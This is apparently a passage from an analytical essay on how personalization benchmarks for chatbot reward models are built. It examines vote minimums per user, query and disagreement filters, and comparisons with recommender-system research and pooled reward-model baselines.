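The studies can't all have counted votes in the same way. If they had, the 889 users with between five and 24 votes would have cast at most 3,946 votes, or 4.4 each, which is fewer than five. Ryan and colleagues probably counted only the votes that chose a winner, because a tie doesn't produce a preference pair. If so, their minimum keeps a little over 40% of the usable votes. Chen and colleagues found that about 64% of votes on unchanging models in the log to August 2024 chose a winner. At that rate, a visitor has to vote about eight times to produce five pairs.

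For measuring average accuracy, more votes per user don't make up for the lost users. Suppose a system's true accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 30% of each user's votes are targets. The average over users then has a standard error of about 1 point with a minimum of five votes, 1.5 points with 25, and 2 points with 50. Higher minimums are worthwhile only for questions that can't be answered with only a few votes per user.

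### Which questions each minimum can answer

Two votes per user are enough to test first-contact adaptation, in which a system uses one choice to help predict the next. This matters to any chatbot company with new customers. SynthesizeMe needs extra votes to check its hypotheses, but a simpler method could use just two. Several thousand users in the 2023 release probably have between two and four votes, so such a test could include many of the people that the five-vote minimum removes.

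Five votes are enough to study learning from a short history if researchers average over many users. The 50/20/30 split leaves one or two of the five for the test, so a single user's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A user with 25 votes has about 12 for learning, 5 for checking and 8 for the test. A user with 50 votes has 25, 10 and 15. With records this long, researchers can give a system increasing amounts of one person's history and see when it stops improving.

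Telling whether one person's taste is stable takes still more votes. Suppose someone chooses the shorter answer 80% of the time in the first half of their record and 50% of the time in the second. With 25 votes, the standard error of this 30-point difference is about 18 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 100 votes, the standard error is about 9 points, and the change would be fairly clear. Only the 42 heaviest voters average that many votes, which would also have to be spread over enough time for their tastes to change. The 2023 release covers about three months.

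### How accuracy changes with more votes

Ryan and colleagues tested how SynthesizeMe's accuracy depends on the number of context votes, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by almost 0.8 percentage points for each additional vote between two and 15, or about 10 points in total. With five context votes, the judge did better than with no information about the user.

More votes seem to help, but part of the rise may come from a change in which users are included. For each number N, Ryan and colleagues kept only the users with at least N context votes and gave the judge N of each user's votes, chosen at random. The group therefore shrinks from nearly everyone at two votes to only heavy voters at 15.

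If a judge predicts the choices of 80 light voters with 58% accuracy and those of 20 heavy voters with 68%, however many of their votes it sees, its average accuracy is 60% across all 100 voters and 68% when only the heavy voters remain. The curve rises by eight points even though additional votes didn't improve predictions for any voter. Heavy voters might be easier to predict if, for example, they kept asking about the same subject. They might also be harder to predict, in which case the curve understates the value of more votes.

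The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few users. The benchmark's 89 Arena test users have 514 context votes in total. If each has at least three, as the five-vote minimum implies, at most 20 of them can have 15 or more.

On PRISM, accuracy didn't rise with more votes in the same way. Ryan and colleagues think this is because a participant's additional pairs usually concern the same few topics. If so, the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much a system can learn about someone. Researchers could test this by holding the number of pairs constant and varying the number of conversations they come from.

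For P-GenRM, the reward model from Alibaba that writes a persona and scoring rules, Zhang and colleagues report a much earlier plateau. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version with one to four votes per user and tested it on the Arena half of PersonalRewardBench:

| Votes per user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| Reported error | ±2.7 | ±2.1 | ±1.9 | ±1.6 |

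Zhang and colleagues argue that one vote may be a one-off, two can't establish a pattern, and three are the minimum for judging whether someone is consistent. They therefore use three votes in all their other experiments. The changing mix of users is less of a problem here, because everyone in the benchmark should have at least three context votes.

The plateau is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fourth vote can be useless even when a fifth would help. Suppose a user chooses the shorter answer 80% of the time. A system that predicts the user's preference from the majority of their votes, choosing at random if there is a tie, is right 80% of the time with one vote, about 90% with three, still about 90% with four, and 94% with five. The fourth vote adds nothing because it can only confirm the majority or create a tie. P-GenRM is far more complicated than this example, but a test that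 stops at four votes can't show that three are enough.

The low scores with one and two votes must partly reflect how P-GenRM was trained, as well as how little so few votes reveal about a user. With one vote, P-GenRM scored 59.8%, while a pooled reward model of the same size in the same paper scored 67.2% with no information about the user. P-GenRM should have done about as well by ignoring the vote and predicting what most people like, although the pooled model had the advantage of training on the unfiltered votes, which are far more numerous.

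Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM with three items of history per user on LaMP-QA, the benchmark built from Stack Exchange questions. Each reward model ranked six chatbots in three subject areas, and the researchers compared these rankings with rankings based on the users' rubrics. P-GenRM's average correlation was 0.638, against 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. This lead of 0.019 is the smallest possible, because with six chatbots the correlation for one subject can't change by less than 0.057, which changes the average over three subjects by 0.019. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether three items are enough.

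A system may need fewer votes from each person if it can borrow from similar people. P-GenRM groups users by their inferred preferences and can average scores based on a user's own votes with scores based on similar users' votes. It reached 73.9% on the Arena half by averaging 16 sets of scores based on the user's own votes, and 75.9% when scores from eight similar users were added. With the similar users' scores alone it reached only 66.9%, so other people's votes worked better as a supplement to the user's own than as a replacement.

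The number of votes needed differs between the two methods. SynthesizeMe was still improving at 15 votes, while P-GenRM leveled off at three, with higher accuracy. P-GenRM had been trained on other users' choices, so it may need only a few votes to match a new user to a type it has already seen. A benchmark's minimum shouldn't depend on what one method needs, because a better method may learn from records too short for today's methods.

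### Who passes a high minimum

Frequent voters judge answers differently from newcomers. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of unchanging models in the same calendar month. Votes cast after at least ten earlier ones were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad", a verdict given in about 17% of all votes. People may become harsher with practice, or harsher people may be more likely to keep voting, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. In either case, a benchmark built from frequent voters overrepresents people who are hard to satisfy.

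Individual voters also became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues accounted for who was voting and which models they saw, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month among identifiers that appear over at least a month. Most benchmarks won't show this change, because a vote that rejects both answers doesn't produce a preference pair. Among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is reassuring for benchmarks that use pairs, but the share is an average, and individual tastes could have changed in opposite directions.

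Casting many votes is also different from voting over a long period. The 24,508 identifiers that lasted at least a month, 6% of the total, cast only about 15 votes each on unchanging models. Counting votes on all models would raise this to perhaps 21. Many people who came back for weeks would therefore fail a 25-vote minimum, while someone who spent one long evening comparing chatbots could pass it. The returning users are probably more useful for studying lasting preferences.

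Raising the minimum from five votes to 25 removes most households that share an address but keeps large shared networks. Users with fewer than 25 votes cast about two each on average. Three such people in one household would cast about six votes together, enough to pass a minimum of five but not 25. Twenty of them behind one company or university address would cast about 40 and pass both. Fewer than one in a hundred identifiers reach 25 votes without being a large shared network. We can't say how many of the 115 users in Gârbacea and colleagues' study were really groups. The one whose prompts covered more than 20 topics could have been one person with wide interests or an office sharing an address. Researchers could look for groups using the time and language recorded with each vote, since one person is unlikely to write prompts in three languages within a minute.

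A high minimum may also exclude some of the most loyal users, because the longer someone keeps coming back, the more likely their address is to change.

### What recommender-system research shows about minimums

Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have used such minimums for decades. MovieLens, a film-rating website, is the source of some of the field's most popular datasets, most of which include only users with at least 20 ratings. Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, asked Joseph Konstan, one of the site's founders, why. He replied that researchers needed enough ratings for both training and testing, and could always take a subset to study users with few ratings. The site had also chosen which films new users saw first, so their earliest ratings reflected that selection.

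Beel and Brunel found that this rule removes 42% of users but only 5% of ratings in a sample of about 70,800 users from the only MovieLens dataset without a minimum. The five-vote minimum on Chatbot Arena removes much more, 92.5% of users and most of the votes.

Beel and Brunel then tested six methods of predicting ratings. The typical error (root mean square error, in stars) was 1.03 for users with fewer than 20 ratings and 0.84 for the others. Dropping the light users lowered the overall error from 0.86 to 0.84, but Beel and Brunel stress that it fell only because people for whom the methods worked badly were no longer counted. The six methods ranked in the same order with and without the light users. Beel and Brunel don't expect this to hold for heavier pruning or more varied methods, and they cite an earlier study in which the best methods for users with fewer than eight ratings were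 not the best for everyone else.

*Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025), a bachelor's thesis supervised by Beel, extended the test to five datasets, eleven methods and minimums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In some datasets, as few as 2% of users remained. Traditional methods scored higher when Winter both trained and tested them on the pruned data, but this advantage largely disappeared when the test included all users. On that test, every method did worse as the minimum for the training data rose.

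Winter also reviews research showing that even small changes in the minimum can matter. In one study, minimums of five and ten produced significantly different rankings of methods on some datasets, including sparse ones from Amazon. Another study, of bookmark-sharing websites, found that minimums of two or three gave the results most consistent with the full data.

Beel concludes that researchers short of computing power can train on pruned data but should test on unpruned data. Ryan and colleagues instead trained their pooled reward model on unpruned data and tested it on pruned data. The recommender studies suggest that its accuracy on the 131 Arena users left after pruning may not hold for the thousands who voted two or three times.

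A user can also leave many ratings in a single visit. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking recommender datasets before researchers use them. In two MovieLens datasets, users averaged 166 and 144 ratings, but the median user was active for only about an hour. The mean active period was 95 days in one dataset and 197 in the other, because a minority of users came back over long periods. In the larger dataset, the median gap between a user's ratings was 11 seconds, so users were evidently rating films they already knew, one after another. Volodkevich and colleagues conclude that MovieLens may not represent long-term preferences, even though its users easily pass a minimum of 20 ratings.

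PRISM has the same limitation, since the whole task took participants little more than an hour on average.

### Alternatives to a single cut-off

Researchers could keep everyone with at least two votes and report accuracy separately by the number of context votes. Readers could then look at the results for one or two votes if they are interested in new customers, or for 20 if they are interested in regular users. To show what additional votes add, the researchers would also need to plot accuracy for the same people as their number of context votes increases. Each separate result would rest on fewer target votes, which is a serious drawback for a benchmark with only 284 of them on the Arena side.

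Researchers also have to choose how to average the results. If every target vote counts equally, someone with 100 votes contributes 30 targets and someone with five contributes one or two, so the benchmark mostly measures performance on heavy voters. Researchers can instead average the users' individual accuracies. This gives each user equal weight but makes the average noisier, because many users' accuracies are based on one or two predictions.

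As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues grouped PRISM's test cases by inferred preferences, computed accuracy for each group, and weighted the groups equally. The groups ranged from 18 to 930 cases. P-GenRM's accuracy hardly changed, from 65.3% to 65.2%, but that of a larger pooled model fell from 63.4% to 60.6%. P-GenRM's lead therefore grew from about two points to more than four, so the choice of average can change how much personalization seems to help. A pooled model that mainly serves the largest groups would produce this pattern, but the groups came from P-GenRM's own method, which may have favored it.

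Results at several thresholds are easier to add to existing work. A paper that requires at least five votes per user could repeat its main comparison with minimums of two, ten and 25. If the same method wins each time, the choice of minimum probably doesn't affect that conclusion. If the winner changes, readers need to know which kind of user each method suits. Beel and Brunel similarly advise researchers who prune data to report results for both the full dataset and the subset.

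For measuring lasting preferences, a minimum number of voting days makes more sense than a minimum number of votes. Five votes on five separate days are better evidence of whether a taste persists than 50 votes in one evening. Chatbot Arena records the time of each vote, so the rule would be easy to apply there, although changes of IP address would still hide some returning users. The same rule would remove almost everyone from PRISM. A minimum number of topics would suit PRISM better, because six pairs from one prompt would no longer count as six separate pieces of evidence. But someone would have to decide when two prompts are about the same topic, and people with one strong interest would be excluded even if their taste in answers was consistent.

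Researchers could also apply the query and disagreement filters only to the target votes. PersonalRewardBench applies them to the user's context as well, so a person with 20 votes can be excluded because only four pass. Some of the other 16 might still show that the user likes short explanations. Filtering only the targets would keep more users without lowering the standard for the test, but it might give the system some misleading context.

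Finally, a benchmark can report different kinds of generalization separately. *HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) does this with Amazon reviews from about 54 million users. Models are trained to predict the next product a user will review, then tested on known and new users, before and after the start of 2020. The table shows how often the right product was among a model's top ten suggestions.

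| Test | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Known users, before 2020 | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| New users, before 2020 | 26.2% | 17.8% |
| Known users, from 2020 | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| New users, from 2020 | 6.7% | 2.8% |

The two models do equally well on the usual test, which uses known users and the same period, but SASRec does much better with new users. The later period is harder still, even with known users. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of product codes, which give the models no information about products that appeared after training. A system that reads the text of chatbot answers wouldn't have quite the same problem, so we shouldn't expect as large a drop. But a personalization benchmark could easily report results for early and late target votes separately, to show whether a user's old votes remain useful.

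### An experiment that would settle the choice

The 2023 release contains enough data for a first version of the missing experiment. Researchers would take the 115 users with at least 25 votes and set aside each user's last seven votes as targets. They would then give each method 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of the user's earlier votes, chosen at random, and repeat the draw many times. Every point on a method's curve would cover the same users and targets, so a rise could only come from the additional votes. The point where the curve flattened would show how many votes were enough for that method.

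The next step would be to compare these heavy voters with people who left only two votes, giving the system one context vote per user. If it predicted both groups' votes equally well, a high minimum would mainly make the benchmark less precise. If it did much worse on the two-vote users, results from heavy voters would be a poor guide to how well personalization works for most visitors. The votes would have to come from the same weeks and similar kinds of prompts, since the groups may differ in both.

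This design gives about 800 target votes from the heavy voters, but only about 100 would remain if they passed PersonalRewardBench's filters at the same rate as the benchmark's other pairs. The standard error would then be around five points, which is small enough to detect a gain as large as the one P-GenRM showed between one and three votes, but too large to tell whether the tenth vote adds anything. The log to August 2024 has far more users who voted frequently, and LMSYS could allow a much more precise version of this test by releasing the text for some of them, with private information removed.

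## Whether a vote cast to test a model shows a personal preference

Requiring a minimum number of votes per user gives a benchmark enough data, but those votes may still reflect little of the user's personal taste. If most votes come from people testing the models, a system may score well by identifying the correct answer instead of adapting to the user's preferences.

Ryan and colleagues remove queries that seem to test a model's ability. Suppose a user asks two chatbots to sort seven numbers and only one gets the order right. Almost everyone who checks will vote for the correct answer, so the vote shows which answer was correct and perhaps whether the user was paying attention.

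The opposing argument is that people test models on things that matter to them and judge the answers by their own standards. A programmer who tests chatbots on a small coding task may vote for the answer with more comments, and would probably choose the same way at work. The choice of test also reflects a person's interests, since someone who tests every model on chess is probably interested in chess.

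### What people vote on when a question has a right answer

Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students check the answers in a sample of Arena battles against outside sources, which took three to five minutes per battle. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 90% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B, but only 79% when it faced GPT-3.5.

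Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer, and the lower agreement among ordinary voters mainly to mistakes and missed factual errors. If they are right, a vote on a factual question can show that the voter didn't check the answer, which is information about the voter but not a preference.

Many questions with a right answer never produce a preference pair, because both models get them right and the user declares a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 Arena queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Between 30% and 40% of all battles in their data were draws, so the most objective queries probably produced a winner a little over half the time.

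A user testing a model may vote for one answer because the other was wrong, or because both were right and the user liked that one better. Only the second reason shows a personal preference, and the vote alone doesn't show which reason the user had.

### Frequent voters also write test questions

Ryan and colleagues limited the Arena data to users with at least five votes. Their query filter then removed 61% of the remaining pairs, cutting them from 10,092 to 3,927.

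The filter may have judged a smaller share of the pairs unsuitable, because Ryan and colleagues seem to have applied the five-pair minimum again after this step. A user with ten pairs, four of them suitable, would then have lost all ten. The step removed 651 users, who could each have had up to four suitable pairs, or 2,604 in total. The filter therefore judged between 35% and 61% of the pairs unsuitable.

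Neither figure estimates the share of testers, because the filter also rejects translation requests from people who needed the translation and accepts poem requests made only to compare two models.

The filter judges each query separately, which suits people who visit for more than one reason. Someone might ask a trick question to test the chatbots and then ask for help with a cover letter. The filter can remove the trick question and keep the cover letter request, whereas removing the user would discard both.

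But researchers can notice some tests only by comparing a user's prompts with one another. A request for a limerick about a cat looks like a creative task, but if the same user has sent it 15 times, it is probably a standard test.

Filtering out users based on how they vote is risky. Chiang and colleagues tried a method that flags people whose votes differ too much from earlier votes on the same models. They tested it on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. This method could help protect a leaderboard, but it could also flag people with unusual tastes, whom a personalization benchmark needs.

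### How people "vibe-test" models

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that testing a model can involve personal taste. It is a study of "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge it by their experience instead of benchmark scores.

In a survey of 51 volunteers recruited through social media, nearly all of them technical, 82% said they had tested models this way. The most common methods were trying a task from their own work and comparing answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. These results give both sides of the argument some support, because correctness mattered to nearly all respondents but many also cared about qualities on which people differ.

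Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Language models extracted the individual tests, and the researchers checked them by hand. People varied the type and difficulty of the task, how much context they gave, how strict their requirements were, and how much they deliberately left vague. They judged the answers on accuracy and clarity, but also on tone, mental effort and how well the model handled vague requests.

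These comparisons can't show how often people test models without expressing a personal preference, because Itzhak and colleagues included only reports that contained subjective judgments. People who write publicly about a model have also usually thought about it more than someone who types one riddle and votes.

### An experiment with coding problems

Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether the winner depends on who is asking. They wrote four personas, from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise answers. For each persona, GPT-5.1 rewrote 100 short Python problems to reflect that person's needs. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the problems without adding anything personal.

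LLM judges took each persona's point of view when comparing the answers. If only one answer passed the problem's automatic tests, it won. Otherwise the winner depended on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by how much the persona cared about them. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI.

| Persona | Original problem | Neutral paraphrase | Rewritten for the persona |
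|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Rewriting the prompt changed the winner for the beginner and the intermediate learner. GPT-5.1 tends to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explains more, like a tutor. When the prompt included a request for an explanation, GPT-5.1 provided one too. The effect was also large when GPT-5.1 was compared with GPT-4o, but much smaller between two Qwen models. Across all four pairs of models, neutral paraphrases never changed a win rate by more than eight percentage points.

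The first column matters more for the argument about testers. All four personas judged answers to the same coding problems, whose solutions a computer can check. Both models solved about 94% of them, but GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time with the beginner and 91% with the advanced developer. A vote on a coding test can therefore depend almost entirely on personal preference when both answers are correct.

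The rewritten prompts made the personas' choices more alike. When a prompt states what the user wants, both models can respond to that, which leaves less for a personalized reward model to infer from earlier votes. A bare test question leaves the style of the answer open, so a vote on it may reveal more about the voter than a vote on a carefully written request for help.

The researchers gave the personas their preferences, so it isn't surprising that the LLM judges followed them. To see whether people would choose the same way, the researchers had six graduate students judge 32 of the comparisons while imagining themselves as one of two personas. On the original problems, the students agreed with the judges 89% of the time, although the researchers had left out comparisons on which the judges disagreed too much. On the rewritten problems, the students agreed with the judges 50% of the time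 and with one another only 40%. Itzhak and colleagues call this part inconclusive because it included only eight comparisons and the students found the long answers tiring.

The result also depends on both answers being correct. Chatbots made more mistakes in 2023, so a vote on a coding test in the 2023 Arena release is more likely to reflect which code worked. The experiment shows that votes on test questions can reflect personal taste, but it doesn't measure how often they did in the Arena.

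### How many mistakes the query filter makes

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the researchers' labels 83% of the time. Ryan and colleagues don't report how the errors divide between unsuitable pairs it accepted and suitable pairs it rejected, though the split matters a lot.

If the filter kept 39% of 3,000 pairs, the same share it kept on Chatbot Arena, it would keep 1,170. At 83% accuracy, it would misclassify 510 of the 3,000 pairs. The table shows three possibilities.

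| Assumption about the errors | Suitable pairs lost | Unsuitable pairs kept | Unsuitable share of the pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% of each kind misjudged | 170 of 1,000 | 340 of 2,000 | 29% |
| It only lets unsuitable pairs through | 0 of 660 | 510 of 2,340 | 44% |
| It only rejects suitable pairs | 510 of 1,680 | 0 of 1,320 | 0% |

The first row is the most natural guess. It implies that nearly three in ten of the remaining pairs fail the researchers' own criteria, because the filter starts with twice as many unsuitable pairs as suitable ones. But if the five-pair minimum was applied again, as many as 65% of the Arena pairs may have passed the query filter itself. With the same error rates, only about 7% of the pairs it kept would then be unsuitable, though it would still remove 17% of the suitable ones.

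The disagreement filter can remove some of the unsuitable pairs that the query filter lets through, such as those for a sorting task on which every judge picks the correct answer, but it can't restore the suitable pairs that the query filter rejected.

Ryan and colleagues could narrow this range by publishing the two error rates separately, ideally measured on a few hundred new labels. Several people should label each pair, because the criteria depend on whether reasonable people could disagree, and a single labeler can only guess whether others would.

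Another option is to ask voters how strongly they feel. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants whether one answer was slightly or much better, and tested its reward models only on the strong preferences, because people repeated them more consistently. This filter relies on the voter instead of a language model's guess, but a voter can also strongly prefer one answer because the other is wrong.

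### What is lost with factual and coding questions

The query filter rejects questions with one correct answer, but people still differ on how they want such answers presented. Asked for the boiling point of ethanol, one chatbot might reply "78 °C", while another might add the Fahrenheit figure and explain how pressure changes the boiling point. A cook and a chemistry student could reasonably prefer different replies.

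A vote rarely shows whether the user chose an answer for its content or its presentation. The reason is easier to identify when both answers to a factual question are correct, because they then differ mostly in length, tone and detail. Removing all such questions therefore discards some of the clearest evidence of users' style preferences.

Filtering also leaves the benchmark with fewer short coding tasks. Software was the most common subject on the site, and many programmers want a chatbot that writes code the way they like it. The benchmark is therefore less useful for judging whether personalization would help them.

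A better rule might keep a factual question if both answers are correct and differ noticeably in presentation. The written criteria already make a similar exception for trick questions. Applying the rule to all factual questions would require checking whether the answers are correct. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, could not always do this, though current models would do it much better.

### Side effects of the disagreement filter

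The disagreement filter removes pairs on which all five LLM judges agree, which lowers those judges' scores by construction. Suppose the judges are unanimous on 600 of 1,000 pairs and match the user on 450 of those. On the other 400 pairs, each judge matches the user 220 times. Each judge's accuracy is then 67% before the filter and 55% after it, although neither the judges nor the users have changed. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that LLM judges are poor at predicting ordinary votes.

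Models that weren't on the panel lose less accuracy, because the filter didn't select pairs on which they struggle. Without information about the user, Llama 3.3 70B, which was on the panel, predicts 57% of the Arena test votes. Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller but newer and wasn't on the panel, predicts 61%. The gap is about the size of the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence of this effect, but comparisons between the two groups of models are unfair either way.

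Agreement among LLM judges is also weak evidence that people would agree. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of a sample of 300 prompts, while people agreed on about 80%. As *LLMAdBench* points out, adding more LLM judges doesn't necessarily add independent measurements of a preference. Judges with similar tendencies can all favor an answer that many people dislike.

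In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers written with and without access to their personal information. Automatic evaluators chose the personalized answers much more often than the participants did. A panel of five such evaluators could be unanimous on pairs where users disagreed.

The filter may most harm users whose tastes differ from the judges'. Suppose all five judges favor thorough answers and one user consistently picks short ones. If the filter removes pairs on which every judge disagrees with the user, as Ryan and colleagues seem to intend, it treats this user's most distinctive votes as accidents or sabotage.

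The filter can keep careless votes. Judges often disagree because two answers are about equally good, and a user who sees little difference may click on either. The filter keeps that user's vote as well as the vote of a user who cares a great deal about the small difference.

The votes of the ten people who voted twice in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give a rough estimate of how predictable preferences are. If people have a usual choice and sometimes depart from it at random, even a perfect model of a person would predict only about 71% of slight preferences and 85% of strong ones. A score near 100% is therefore unrealistic if most of the pairs left in the benchmark are close calls.

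### What would settle the question

The simplest step is for a site to ask voters, before showing the answers, "Do you need this answer, or are you testing the models?" Researchers could then check how well a filter that uses only the text can identify testers.

Asking people to explain a vote afterward is less reliable. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studies compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena, where voters can attach labels such as "complete" or "superficial". When a prompt had been asked before, the site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of streaming a new one word by word. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it less complete and more often incorrect when it appeared at once. So a vote can depend on something other than correctness or taste, and the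 voter may sincerely give a different reason. Ordinary differences in speed are less of a concern, because slower streaming had no detectable effect on the votes.

Having each person vote twice on the same pair would separate taste from chance, but not from correctness, since a careful person will choose the right answer both times. Researchers would therefore need many people to judge each pair twice. If 95 out of 100 people agree on one answer both times, the pair probably has a right answer. If 60 choose one answer both times and 40 choose the other both times, the difference is a matter of taste. If most people switch, the votes are mainly noise. Repeating this for test questions and requests for help would show how much the votes on each kind reflect taste.

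The most direct check is whether a user's test votes predict the same user's votes on requests for help, and vice versa. Because most people share some preferences, these predictions should be compared with predictions from a stranger's test votes. If the user's own votes predict better, test votes contain information about that user's preferences that a benchmark could use.

Researchers could try a limited version with the log to August 2024. It has no text, but Chen and colleagues describe two useful features: the length of both answers, and a language model's tag for prompts with a real-world application. The tag is a rough substitute for knowing who needed an answer. For voters with dozens of votes, researchers could measure how often each person chose the longer answer on untagged prompts, and see whether this predicts their choices on tagged ones. They would have to compare votes on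 the same pairs of models, because stronger models may also write longer answers. If people who like long answers on untagged prompts also like them on tagged ones, the case for discarding test votes would be weaker, at least for learning how long an answer each person wants.

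## Whether a higher benchmark score means the model knows the user

Even if most votes in a benchmark reflect personal taste, a model can predict many of them by learning what voters have in common. In the first tests on PersonalRewardBench, the most accurate model on the Chatbot Arena half was given a description of each user, but a pooled model without descriptions got only two fewer votes right. A score therefore means little unless we know how a similar model scores without the user's history.

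### What the first tests found

Ryan and colleagues tested four methods that learn from a person's earlier votes, including their own, SynthesizeMe, which works in plain text. For each of these votes, a language model speculates about what the user might like and predicts the choice, and the method keeps only the reasoning behind correct predictions. It tries ten random selections of votes, keeps the one that best predicts the user's validation votes, and turns it into a persona. A second round of trials selects past votes to show the judge as examples.

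The other three methods describe the user in numbers. GPO (Group Preference Optimization) converts past votes into lists of numbers and passes them to a small network, which has practiced on other users. VPL (Variational Preference Learning) compresses several votes into one list, which the reward model reads along with each new answer. PAL (Pluralistic Alignment) treats a user as a mixture of typical tastes. Ryan and colleagues used two of these, so a single number w between 0 and 1 describes each user:

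a = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are lists of numbers that represent the two typical tastes, and a is the list for the user's own taste. An answer represented by the list f gets the score f · a, which is higher when f and a point in similar directions.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama models of three sizes. The SynthesizeMe row gives the best result from up to five versions, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

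| Method | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no user information | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| LLM judge with demographics | – | – | – | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | – | 58.3 | 58.2 | – |
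| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | – | 56.8 | 54.2 | – |
| Pooled reward model | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Pooled reward model with personas | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |

SynthesizeMe clearly helped the larger judges. (The abstract reports a gain of 4.4 points on Arena rather than 5.3 because it compares SynthesizeMe with a judge that kept ChatGPT-style notes on the user.) Demographic details helped the smallest judge more than SynthesizeMe did, but slightly lowered the largest judge's score.

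In SynthesizeMe, personas helped less than examples of the user's past votes. On Arena, the 70B judge scored 62.0% with examples alone and 53.7% with personas alone, which was lower than its score with no information about the user. The pattern on PRISM was similar. But examples can help a judge even if they reveal nothing about the user, because any real votes show how people on the site tend to choose. The researchers did not rule this out, which would have required showing the judge a stranger's votes.

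### How small a difference the test can detect

The reward models' Arena percentages all match whole numbers of votes out of 284, the number of target votes from the 89 test users. The 70B pooled model got 203 right and the version with personas got 205. Both models judged the same votes, so the comparison depends only on the votes where they differed. If they differed on two and the personas helped both times, chance alone would produce that lead one time in four. If they differed on more, a lead of at least two would be even more likely by chance. With personas, the 3B model got the same number right and the 8B model got three fewer. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the gains for reward models fall within the confidence intervals, and they recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges.

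Those intervals are about five points either way. They come from bootstrapping, which redraws votes at random from the test set many times and measures how much the accuracy varies. The standard formula for independent votes gives almost the same answer for the pooled model:

1.96 × √(0.715 × 0.285 / 284) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

But the votes are not independent. If a model wrongly infers that someone likes long answers, it may get all of that person's votes wrong. If each user casts m votes and the model's successes on them have correlation ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 would widen the Arena interval from 5.2 to 5.8 points, and the PRISM interval, with eight votes per user, from 1.7 to 2.2. Resampling whole users instead of single votes accounts for this correlation.

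The judges' intervals are even narrower, at about four points. The judges' scores match fractions of 568, which is twice 284, so each judge probably saw every pair in both orders and the bootstrap counted the two judgments as separate evidence. A second judgment of the same vote adds little information about how the method would do with other votes.

There is stronger evidence that SynthesizeMe helps judges than that it helps reward models. It raised the score in 12 of 14 further tests with Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, although the gains on Arena were only 0.4 to 3.2 points.

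### What a pooled model learns about the crowd

The pooled 70B model beat the plain 70B judge by almost 15 points on Arena without knowing who was voting. It had learned from thousands of votes what the site's visitors tended to like. (The gap overstates this somewhat, because the disagreement filter had removed pairs that this judge found easy.)

A personalized reward model can score higher by learning what the crowd prefers, without learning much about the individual user. Suppose one trained on Arena votes scores 70%, an untrained judge 57%, and a pooled model trained on the same votes 69%. The personalized model beats the judge by 13 points, but 12 of those come from learning the crowd's preferences. The right baseline is the best pooled model that researchers can train on the same data. None of the four methods beat that baseline on its own, and only adding the personas to the pooled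 model improved on it slightly. In PRISM-X, pooled tuning likewise produced most of the improvement that real participants noticed.

The pooled model had more data to train on, because methods that need context votes could not use the unfiltered votes. At most 10,092 of its 23,025 Arena examples came from users with five or more votes. More than half therefore came from users with fewer votes, so these users are still useful for training. The training data also included the test users' own context votes, without their identities, but these were a small part of the total.

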